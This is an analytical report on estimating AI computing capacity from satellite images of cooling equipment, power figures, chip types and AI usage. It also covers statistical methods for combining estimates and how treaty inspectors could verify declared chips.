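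### Satellite images of cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. In most AI data centres this equipment stands beside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres wide, show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels 30 centimetres wide or smaller.

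Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and a standard engineering conversion leads to almost the same answer:

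1. 144,480 ÷ 3 gallons per minute per cooling ton = 48,160 cooling tons.
2. 48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts.

Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as a chip count, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model on those same figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that range is about 210 to 420 megawatts.

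Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see, as with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

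### Construction progress, company statements and local reporting

Dated images show how far construction has got, which company announcements sometimes overstate. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt Ajman site were complete. In an image from 3 April, the foundations were still unfinished. An analyst for the Federation of American Scientists judged the claim inaccurate, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was promising only a first phase by December 2026.

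A finished building may still be empty. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for signs that the cooling was running, such as water vapour above the towers and coloured smears where fan blades had moved while the satellite took its picture. It also used parked cars as a clue. These signs are good evidence that a building is operating, but they can't be used to tell how many of its servers are running.

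Company statements can supply details that images don't show, such as the type and number of chips, but vary in quality. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI's researchers could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the IT power operating at the time at 239 megawatts, rising to 946 by June.

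The company's filing for its stock-market listing was more precise. It described the first group of chips as about 110,000 GB200 processors (B200 chips in Nvidia's large racks) with 210 megawatts of "compute power". That is 1,909 watts per chip, close to the 1,833 watts that a B200 needs with its share of the server, so Epoch took "compute power" to mean the servers alone. The company could also have honestly quoted 239 megawatts of IT power, which includes the other computing equipment, or about 335 megawatts for the whole facility, which is the IT power multiplied by the usual 1.4 to account for cooling.

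Local people sometimes find what official records leave out. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over Colossus 1 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15. An assessor relying on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines.

### From megawatts to chips

To turn facility power into chips, an assessor removes cooling and other overhead, then divides by the power that each chip needs with its share of the server and other computing equipment:

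**IT power = facility power ÷ ratio of facility power to IT power**

**chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)**

**H100e = chips × speed of each chip relative to an H100**

The 1.14 is Epoch AI's allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers.

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas is a good test case, because its builder, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 103 megawatts of IT power per building. Epoch AI also had six sources on facility power, some of them direct reports and others calculations from cooling equipment or chips. They gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. The campus has eight buildings:

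1. 8 × 147 = 1,176 megawatts of facility power.
2. 1,176 ÷ 1.427 (the ratio of 147 to 103) = 824 megawatts of IT power.
3. 1,833 watts × 1.14 = 2,090 watts per B200.
4. 824 megawatts ÷ 2,090 watts = about 394,000 chips.
5. 394,000 × 2.53 = about 997,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 1,019,000, only 2 percent more. Without Crusoe's disclosure, however, an assessor would have had to infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, and 824 megawatts could support very different amounts of compute depending on the chip.

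| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 (2020) | 926 W | 890,000 | 280,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,454 W | 567,000 | 567,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,090 W | 394,000 | 997,000 |

Assuming H100s instead of B200s would lower the compute estimate by 43 percent, while the lowest of the six power estimates is 27 percent below the highest. Once an assessor has a reasonable power figure, identifying the chips is probably more useful than refining that figure.

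Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power but about 81,000 H100e, because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. At that ratio, Abilene's 824 megawatts would provide about 393,000 H100e. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site's compute can grow faster than its power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's power will grow by two-thirds by 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its compute grows about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e.

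### Planned, connected and drawn power at Abilene

The estimate depends even more on the stage of construction than on the chip. In January 2026, two of Abilene's eight buildings were operating, a new 1-gigawatt substation was nearly complete, and OpenAI still planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, though that plan has since been dropped. The table converts each power figure into a number of B200 chips. The last row assumes a meter showed the two operating buildings drawing an average of 70 percent of their capacity.

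| Power figure in January 2026 | IT power | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planned, with the expansion | 1,472 MW | 1,780,000 |
| Planned, eight buildings | 824 MW | 997,000 |
| Connected through the new substation | 701 MW | 848,000 |
| Capacity of the two operating buildings | 206 MW | 249,000 |
| Average draw of those two buildings | 144 MW | 175,000 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. The fourth row is the right one for the compute installed and working at the time. Average power draw undercounts chips because idle or lightly loaded ones use less power.

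Deciding which buildings are operating takes judgement. According to Cleanview, the first 200 megawatts at Abilene began receiving power in September 2025, but Epoch AI counted only one building, with 103 megawatts, as fully operational at that time. Epoch's April 2026 report, *OpenAI Stargate*, lists Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts and 500,000 H100e, while another version of the report lists 0.3 gigawatts and 250,000 H100e. The lower figure fits Oracle's statement on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operational. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a March image, but Epoch now dates their opening to late May.

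Epoch's current total for Abilene is also partly extrapolated. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch counts the last two as operating from 1 November because an earlier building took about seven months to go from a similar stage to opening. Without them, the total would be 764,000 H100e.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

The same conversion works for a whole company that discloses its total power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100e.

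OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI considers IT power 90 percent likely, partly because the industry usually quotes it and partly because facility power would give just over 1 million H100e, which the researchers found surprisingly low. The second reason is sensible, but it means that they chose an input partly based on the result they expected.

OpenAI also did not list its chips. Its 1.9 gigawatts would have powered 1.3 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all B200s. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. After allowing for rounding and other errors, Epoch estimated a median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

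Spending provides a mostly separate check on estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch calculated that OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year would have paid for about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The two methods agreed less closely a year earlier, when spending gave 506,000 H100e and power gave 384,000.

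Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by as much as about 25 percent, to nearly 2.2 million H100e. Whether to count them depends on the question, because they run OpenAI's models but OpenAI can't reassign them to research.

### The compute that five developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to five leading developers at the end of 2025, including chips that are idle at times.

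| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
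| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Disclosed chip counts |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because the company has disclosed so much about its two Memphis sites. They held about 554,000 H100e, and Epoch added 61,000 for chips elsewhere, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch's documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 and includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next group of chips was already running.

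The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute had been in the same proportion, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch's interval. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year or paid less for its chips. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, which supports the higher, power-based estimate.

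For DeepMind, Epoch AI started with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimated that 69 percent, or 3.42 million, were operating. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumed that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other:

**0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%**

**3.42 million × 46% = about 1.6 million H100e**

Only the even split comes from Google. Epoch says the other two percentages involve significant guesswork, which is why the interval is wide. The estimate for Meta has a similar weakness, because Meta doesn't say how it divides its chips between its AI lab and selecting posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch's median estimate of the lab's share is 52 percent, with a range of 33 to 81 percent.

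Counting chips by owner would attribute the ones OpenAI uses at Abilene to Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. In May 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which changed the user of about 276,000 H100 equivalents but not their owner or location.

### How much the lists of sites miss

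Lists of data centres include only the sites that somebody has found. To estimate how much a list misses, an assessor compares it with a total from another source, usually chip sales:

**coverage = compute at listed sites ÷ estimated total compute**

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used this method in November 2025, when the current list began. The list's 13 American sites held about 2.5 million H100e, around a sixth of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide.

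An older list of AI clusters, groups of chips that work together, had similar coverage. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that the list included 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity as of early 2025. The share ranged from 43 percent for Meta to zero for Apple, with Amazon's cloud business at 10 percent. The list included 20 to 37 percent of H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs.

Coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor, and the list had only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. But it had 10 to 20 percent of IDC's estimate of all Chinese compute, about the same as its coverage worldwide. That share would be too high if IDC's total left out many chips.

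The newer list has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. Researchers now order new satellite images, sometimes use drone and thermal images, and include smaller sites outside the United States. Enormous new campuses have probably raised coverage too, because a few entries can add a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, at 1,037. The rise from 10–20 percent to 46 percent isn't due to better searching alone, because the two lists have different rules for what to include.

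Dividing the compute at the listed sites by 46 percent can't confirm the world total estimated from chip sales, because Epoch used that total to calculate the percentage.

A list of known sites leaves out the compute at any site the researchers missed. Many data centres below 100 megawatts attract little attention, and together they could hold a lot of compute. The list also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Individual entries can be too high, as Abilene's apparently was in April, so the listed total is a safe minimum only if such errors are small compared with the missing compute. The missing share is probably large in China, where Horinger's 81,000 H100e are less than 5 percent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country.

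## Checking a chip count against AI use and combining estimates

An assessor can also estimate a country's chip count from AI use, without sales records, indictments or satellite images. The assessor adds up how much people use AI, works out how many chips that use would keep busy, and then allows for idle ones. Nick Corvino did this for China at ChinaTalk in April 2026, the day after his colleague Aqib Zakaria published a count of the chips themselves. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because Corvino had to guess how many of China's chips are idle.

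### From workloads to chips

Corvino started with inference and measured each kind of use in H100e running around the clock. His largest category is business use through APIs, the paid connections that let a company's software send requests to a model. He began with American figures, because OpenAI had disclosed that around 200 organisations used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. A token is a word or part of a word. He assumed that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour:

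1. 200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens a year.
2. 290 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours = about 33 billion tokens an hour.
3. 33 billion ÷ 0.8 million = about 41,000 H100e.

Other American providers disclose less, so he estimated their business use mostly from how successful they seemed. He then put China at 40 percent of the American total, or 50,000 H100e, and thought anything from 20,000 to 70,000 was possible. He estimated all Chinese inference at 237,000 H100e.

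Corvino does not convert tokens to chips at the same rate throughout. He estimated that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need 1,000 H100e. At 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, they would need about 15,600. He may have assumed that casual users get much smaller models.

Training happens in bursts, so he counted it in chip-hours. Scaling up from DeepSeek's disclosed training run to all of China's developers gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, which is 2,336 hours per chip and implies 128,000 H100e. The rest of the calculation is short:

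1. 237,000 ÷ 55% = 431,000 H100e for inference.
2. 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000 (he rounded at the end).
3. 558,000 ÷ 20% = about 2.8 million.

The 55 percent is the share of deployed inference chips that are processing requests at a given moment. It allows for low demand at night and for spare capacity that operators keep for busy periods. The 20 percent is the share of all chips China has bought that are in use for any purpose. It allows for chips in transit, clusters still starting up, reserves, and training chips waiting for the next run.

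### How many chips a token needs

A reader's comment at ChinaTalk cited a figure of 140 trillion tokens a day from China's State Council Information Office. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, which is about 30 times Corvino's 237,000 and far more than any estimate of what China has.

The conversion rate is the most likely cause. Most tokens in a typical request are input from the user, which a chip can process much faster than it can generate an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how many tokens the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips, about 8.5 million H100e, could generate per second when running a large Chinese model. The estimate was 20 billion for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, but only 500 million when the input was 128,000 tokens long.

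If the official 140 trillion includes input, Epoch AI's rates lead to a much smaller number of chips:

| Assumption about the 140 trillion tokens a day | H100e kept busy |
|---|---:|
| 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour | 7.3 million |
| 128,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | about 210,000 |
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | about 77,000 |

The two lower results are probably too low, since Epoch AI assumed Nvidia's best hardware working at full capacity and many Chinese chips are slower. Still, they show that Corvino's 237,000 could be compatible with the official token count. But the check can't confirm his figure, because one of its inputs can vary by a factor of almost a hundred.

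### The divisor that decides the answer

Corvino considered any whole-fleet rate from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The total falls by two-thirds across that range:

| Share of the fleet at work | Total H100e | Drop in the total if the share were one point higher |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5.58 million | 507,000 |
| 15% | 3.72 million | 233,000 |
| 20% | 2.79 million | 133,000 |
| 25% | 2.23 million | 86,000 |
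| 30% | 1.86 million | 60,000 |

He wrote that a shift of one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000. This is the average over the range, (5.58 million − 1.86 million) ÷ 20, but the effect is about 140,000 near his central estimate and more than half a million near 10 percent.

His other inputs matter less. Changing the 55 percent to 40 or 70 percent, the ends of his range, gives a total of 3.6 million or 2.3 million. Changing the figure for business use from 50,000 to 20,000 or 70,000 gives 2.5 million or 3.0 million.

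There is also a problem with what the 20 percent divides. By Corvino's definition it is the share of chips at work, so it should divide the number of chips at work. The 558,000 already includes idle ones, because he had allowed for quiet inference chips with the 55 percent and for training chips that stand idle eight months a year. Without those allowances, the calculation is:

1. 298 million training hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 34,000 H100e at work on average.
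2. 237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e at work.
3. 271,000 ÷ 20% = about 1.4 million.

That is half the published total, and the range becomes 900,000 to 2.7 million. If 271,000 chips were at work in a fleet of 2.8 million, 9.7 percent would be active, slightly below the lowest rate Corvino thought plausible. He could keep the 2.8 million by redefining the 20 percent as the share of chips in service, but reports of idle data centres would then be the wrong evidence for the 20 percent.

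### Rack utilisation and chip utilisation

Corvino based the 20 percent on conversations and on the range others commonly propose. Similar figures had appeared in the press since early 2025, when Chinese publications reported that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity was idle, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. That July, four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30 percent (Malay Mail, 2025).

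Those reports were mainly about a construction boom led by local governments, which built data centres without first finding customers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives the 20 to 30 percent figure only for some data centres in western China, so it would be a big leap to apply it to ByteDance's or Alibaba's own clusters. The Reuters article doesn't define utilisation, so its sources may not have been talking about chips.

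The industry ministry's much higher rate of 71.4 percent, which CCTV News reported, is for racks. An official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines a data centre's utilisation as the number of racks in actual use divided by the total number of racks. Empty racks hold no chips, so a data centre could fill 71.4 percent of its racks and have all of its installed chips working, or none of them. Dividing 558,000 by this rate therefore isn't a sound way to estimate the fleet. It would give 782,000 H100e, less than the 904,000 that Zakaria credits to Chinese chipmakers alone.

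Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, argued in November that operators should measure how much equipment is in racks, how much of it they have allocated to customers, and how much is doing useful work (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). If customers had reserved half of the installed chips and kept 40 percent of those busy, only 20 percent of the installed chips would be working, however full the racks were. So the ministry's 71.4 percent and Corvino's 20 percent could both be right.

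A single national rate hides large differences. Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that China was short of advanced chips in July 2026 while weaker ones stood unused, partly because of software problems. If most of the idle chips are weak, the idle share of computing power is smaller than the idle share of chips.

The 20 percent rate was probably also out of date within months. China's daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June, nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reported that cloud companies were raising prices because hardware was scarce. Corvino modelled fivefold growth in inference by the end of 2026 and, keeping the rate at 20 percent, estimated a fleet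 of about 11 million H100e. The ministry's September total converts to 2.6 million H100e, so either the chips were much busier by then or each one was processing many more tokens.

### What the agreement proves

Zakaria and Corvino worked separately and compared results only when both had finished, according to ChinaTalk. This rules out the simplest explanation for the match, that one of them adjusted an answer to fit the other's. But Corvino noted that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

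However, this check could only have exposed a very large error, because the demand-side range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e covers nearly all of Zakaria's 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A whole-fleet rate of 28 percent would have matched a count of 2 million chips, and a rate of 14 percent would have matched 4 million. Corvino considered both rates plausible.

The two medians were close partly by luck. If we treat both ranges as 90% intervals, two sound and independent methods this uncertain would give medians within 10 percent of each other only about one time in six. The reported figures have also varied. Corvino quoted his colleague's count as 2.7 million, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described the two estimates as converging on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

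It isn't clear that the two totals cover the same chips, either. Zakaria's includes about a million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad, while Corvino described his fleet as every chip China has ever purchased. If he meant that literally, the right comparison is 1.8 million, and matching it would require a rate of 31 percent, just outside his range. If he meant to include rented chips, the rented million could do all the AI work in his estimate with just 26 percent of them busy, and customers presumably try to use the chips they pay for. Probably either Corvino has underestimated demand or Zakaria has overestimated the rentals.

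A stricter test would fix the whole-fleet rate in advance, from measurements at a sample of data centres, and only then compare the totals.

### Three ways to combine two estimates

When two estimates of the same quantity both seem reasonable, an assessor usually wants a single median and range. For example, Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and got 530,000 H100e based on diversions (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million) and 700,000 based on dealers (230,000 to 2.3 million).

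**Averaging draws.** The computer draws one value from each distribution, takes the average, and repeats.

**Mixing.** The computer tosses a coin, draws from whichever distribution wins, and repeats. Statisticians call this a linear pool.

The assessor can combine two estimates by multiplying the probabilities they give each possible total, then rescaling the products to add up to 100 percent.

Treating both estimates as lognormal distributions gives these results:

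| Method | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Averaging draws | 680,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Mixing, half and half | 607,000 | 195,000–1.9 million |
| Multiplying | 605,000 | 275,000–1.3 million |

Epoch AI gave diversion more weight in its average, and a 60–40 split would produce almost exactly its published median of 660,000. The medians differ by only about 12 percent, but the top of the range depends heavily on the method.

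Averaging draws suits the average of two different quantities, such as smuggling in two separate years, but it is harder to defend for a single quantity. If one draw is 300,000 and the other is 1.5 million, at least one must be wrong, and their average of 900,000 may be wrong too. Averaging makes sense only if the two methods err independently, so that a high error in one tends to offset a low error in the other. It also raises the median, because both distributions have long upper tails and a single very high draw dominates the average. Averaging the logarithms of the draws removes this effect and gives 609,000, with an interval of 275,000 to 1.3 million. This is practically the same result as multiplying, which shows how much independence averaging assumes.

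Mixing makes sense when one of two accounts is right and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of how the right formula depends on what the numbers mean, reaches the same conclusion for probabilities. CNAS used a mixture to estimate smuggling in 2024, as the appendix to its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) explains. It gave a 75 percent chance to smuggling mainly through small dealers and a 20 percent chance to smuggling through both dealers and sham cloud companies. The last 5 percent or so covered the possibility that this whole picture was wrong.

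The drawback of mixing is that it never uses the second estimate to narrow the range. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if each expert's range is about as wide as it should be, the mixture is too wide. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width can correct for their overconfidence. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that a mixture may stay overconfident when the experts are all overconfident in much the same way.

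Multiplying the estimates makes the most of the evidence but requires the strongest assumptions, namely that both methods are sound and that their errors are independent. It also gives low probabilities a strong influence on the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with forecasts of which of three beds has a monster under it. A mixture gives Bed 3 a probability of only 49.98 percent. A logarithmic pool, which multiplies the forecasts after weighting them, gives it 94.6 percent, because the forecasts nearly rule out the other two beds.

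The weights can account for partial independence between estimates. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives a weighted logarithmic pool from a model that includes a measure of the dependence between experts. If Epoch AI's two estimates rested on entirely separate evidence, each would get full weight, which gives the table's interval of 275,000 to 1.3 million. If they rested on the same evidence, each would get half weight, and the interval would widen to between 197,000 and 1.9 million.

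The truth is probably in between. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale cases, but account for only about 9,000 H100e. Some of the chips dealers sold in mid-2025 may have been the ones prosecutors traced from Supermicro. Both routes also rely on the same researchers' judgement of which chip models smugglers preferred. A median of about 600,000 with a range of 200,000 to 1.9 million seems safer for this pair than the published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

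### Shared inputs

Dependence between estimates is easier to miss when they appear in different publications. Epoch AI took its range of 38 to 150 sellers from CNAS. That range is based on a count of about 70, which CNAS assumed could be half or double the true number. Epoch AI also based its sales volumes on CNAS's assumption that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, and ChinaTalk built on CNAS's finished estimate.

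If there were really 300 sellers, all three studies would be too low together, and their agreement would give no warning. Suppose several studies each estimate 700,000 H100e, with intervals as wide as that of Epoch AI's resale estimate. All of them use CNAS's range for the number of sellers, and everything else in them is independent. Multiplying the results as though nothing were shared makes the range much too narrow:

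| Studies combined | Treated as fully independent | Allowing for the shared seller count |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 310,000–1.6 million | 270,000–1.8 million |
| 10 | 490,000–1.0 million | 330,000–1.5 million |
| Any number | shrinks towards 700,000 | at least 350,000–1.4 million |

Averaging in more studies can cancel out their separate errors, but not the uncertainty about the number of sellers. One new survey of the market would do more to narrow the range than another ten simulations using the old count.

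Averaging draws has the same weakness. If Epoch AI's two estimates always erred in the same direction and to the same degree, the averages would range from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The published interval is narrower because the simulation sometimes averages a high draw from one estimate with a low draw from the other.

If several estimates share an input, a simulation can account for this by drawing the input once per run and using that value in all of them. Epoch AI does something similar within its resale estimate, where one random factor affects all three parts of 2025. Combining studies by different groups this way requires their code, or at least a full list of their inputs.

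### Reporting an estimate so that others can correct it

ChinaTalk published Corvino's method step by step, which is why an outsider can find the second allowance for idle chips and redo the sum. An assessor who wants corrections of this kind should:

1. Define the quantity: the unit and precision, the date, and whether the count goes by owner, user or location.
2. List every input with its range and source, and mark the ones that are guesses.
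3. State what each percentage is a share of.
4. Give the total at both ends of the input that matters most.
5. Name the inputs taken from other studies, and say which rival estimates the assessor had seen before finishing.
6. Publish the separate estimates next to the combined one, with the pooling method and the weights.
7. Name the evidence that would change the answer, and keep a dated record of revisions.

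The demand-side estimate might read: "Chinese companies' AI work kept about 271,000 H100e busy in early 2026, counting chips in China and abroad. If 10 to 30 percent of their chips were working at any moment, they had between 900,000 and 2.7 million H100e. That percentage is a guess based on conversations, and activity records from a few large operators would be enough to replace it."

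## Verifying declared compute and searching for undeclared compute

Corvino had to guess what share of a country's chips were idle, whereas treaty inspectors would have declarations and activity records to check. But a party that intends to break the rules will try to submit a declaration that looks complete.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' work down into tasks that need different evidence. In simplified form, inspectors have to:

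1. Confirm that declared work is what the owner says it is, for example that a developer trained a model with the data and compute it reported.
2. Account for everything the chips at known sites are doing.
3. Establish that nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips big enough to break the rules.

They considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A treaty limited to that scale could leave universities and small companies alone, but it would miss small violations.

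Inspectors could combine many methods, most of which expose something the inspected party would rather keep private. The table's readiness judgements mostly follow Baker and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, production and supplier records | Chips that nobody declared | Output and customers | Could start now |
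| Counts and cameras on site | Declared chips that are missing or leave | Chip types, numbers and site layout | Could start now, given access |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that have moved | A rough location | Needs more secure chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than declared | When the chips are busy | Unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Data passing between chips | Needs development |
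| Re-running samples of work | False descriptions of training | Models, code and data, unless a secure site does the re-running | Needs sites that both parties trust |
| Logs kept by the chips | Most detail about what each chip did | Activity records | Unsolved security problems |
| Satellite and heat images | Construction and cooling | Little that is not already visible | In use |
| Grid data | Large unexplained loads | Electricity use of unrelated customers | Needs the utility's help |
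| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Whatever staff may disclose | Nearly ready, effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Whatever the agency finds | In use, effectiveness unknown |

### Registers, counts and location reports

A chip register lists every chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors can check it against production records, because each chip that leaves a factory should be in the register or on a list of scrapped chips. Suppose a factory made 500,000 chips, owners registered 470,000 and recyclers certified that they had destroyed 10,000. Inspectors would still need to account for the other 20,000. If suppliers had sent the factory enough memory for 550,000 chips, inspectors would also ask what happened to the rest of the memory.

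*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so the size of any one site matters less.

Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. Their owners would have to report them, and inspectors would count them and install cameras that show whether anyone removes any. This could start immediately if governments granted access.

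Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits. Inspectors would send messages to a chip from servers in known places and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timing replies to servers in several cities would narrow the area. This could show that a chip has not gone to another continent, but probably not which building it is in. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and current chips may not protect that key well enough to stop a state from extracting it.

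The accuracy of a count also depends on how well inspectors can recognise what they are counting. Dummy servers, like those alleged in the Supermicro case, could mislead them.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors who can't examine every chip can check a random sample. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are missing. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present, so for n checks:

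**chance of finding nothing wrong = 0.99ⁿ**

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need to bring this down to 5 percent:

1. 0.99ⁿ = 0.05.
2. n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1.
3. Rounded up, that is 299 checks.

The formula allows for checking the same chip twice. Inspectors would avoid doing that, and then 298 checks are enough. Finding a smaller number of missing chips takes far more work:

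| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 1 percent of a fleet of 10 million chips were missing, about 300 checks would probably detect it, but those 100,000 missing chips would be enough for a very large training run. To have the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips in that fleet, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks. A treaty should therefore specify the number of missing chips that matters, not a percentage.

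The calculation assumes that every chip is equally likely to be picked and that the owner can't predict which will be. In practice, inspectors have to travel to the chips and may not visit every site. If all 1,000 missing chips belong to one of 20 equally large sites and the inspectors visit five, they have only a one-in-four chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check. Checking 15 chips at each of the 20 sites would give them a 96.5 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

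It also assumes that every check is accurate. If inspectors recognised a missing or substitute chip only half the time, they would need 598 checks, and if they never recognised substitutes, no number of checks would reveal them.

Even a correctly identified discrepancy may be an honest mistake. If clerical errors affected 0.5 percent of the entries in an honest register, 298 checks would find at least one discrepancy 78 percent of the time. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how many discrepancies justify a wider inspection, or a clerical error could lead to an accusation.

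The most important assumption is that the register is complete. Even if a check accounts for every registered chip, it can't show whether there are others that were never registered.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A chip can be exactly where its owner said and still be doing forbidden work. Inspectors can compare the hours a site had available with the hours its operator declared:

**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − declared idle time**

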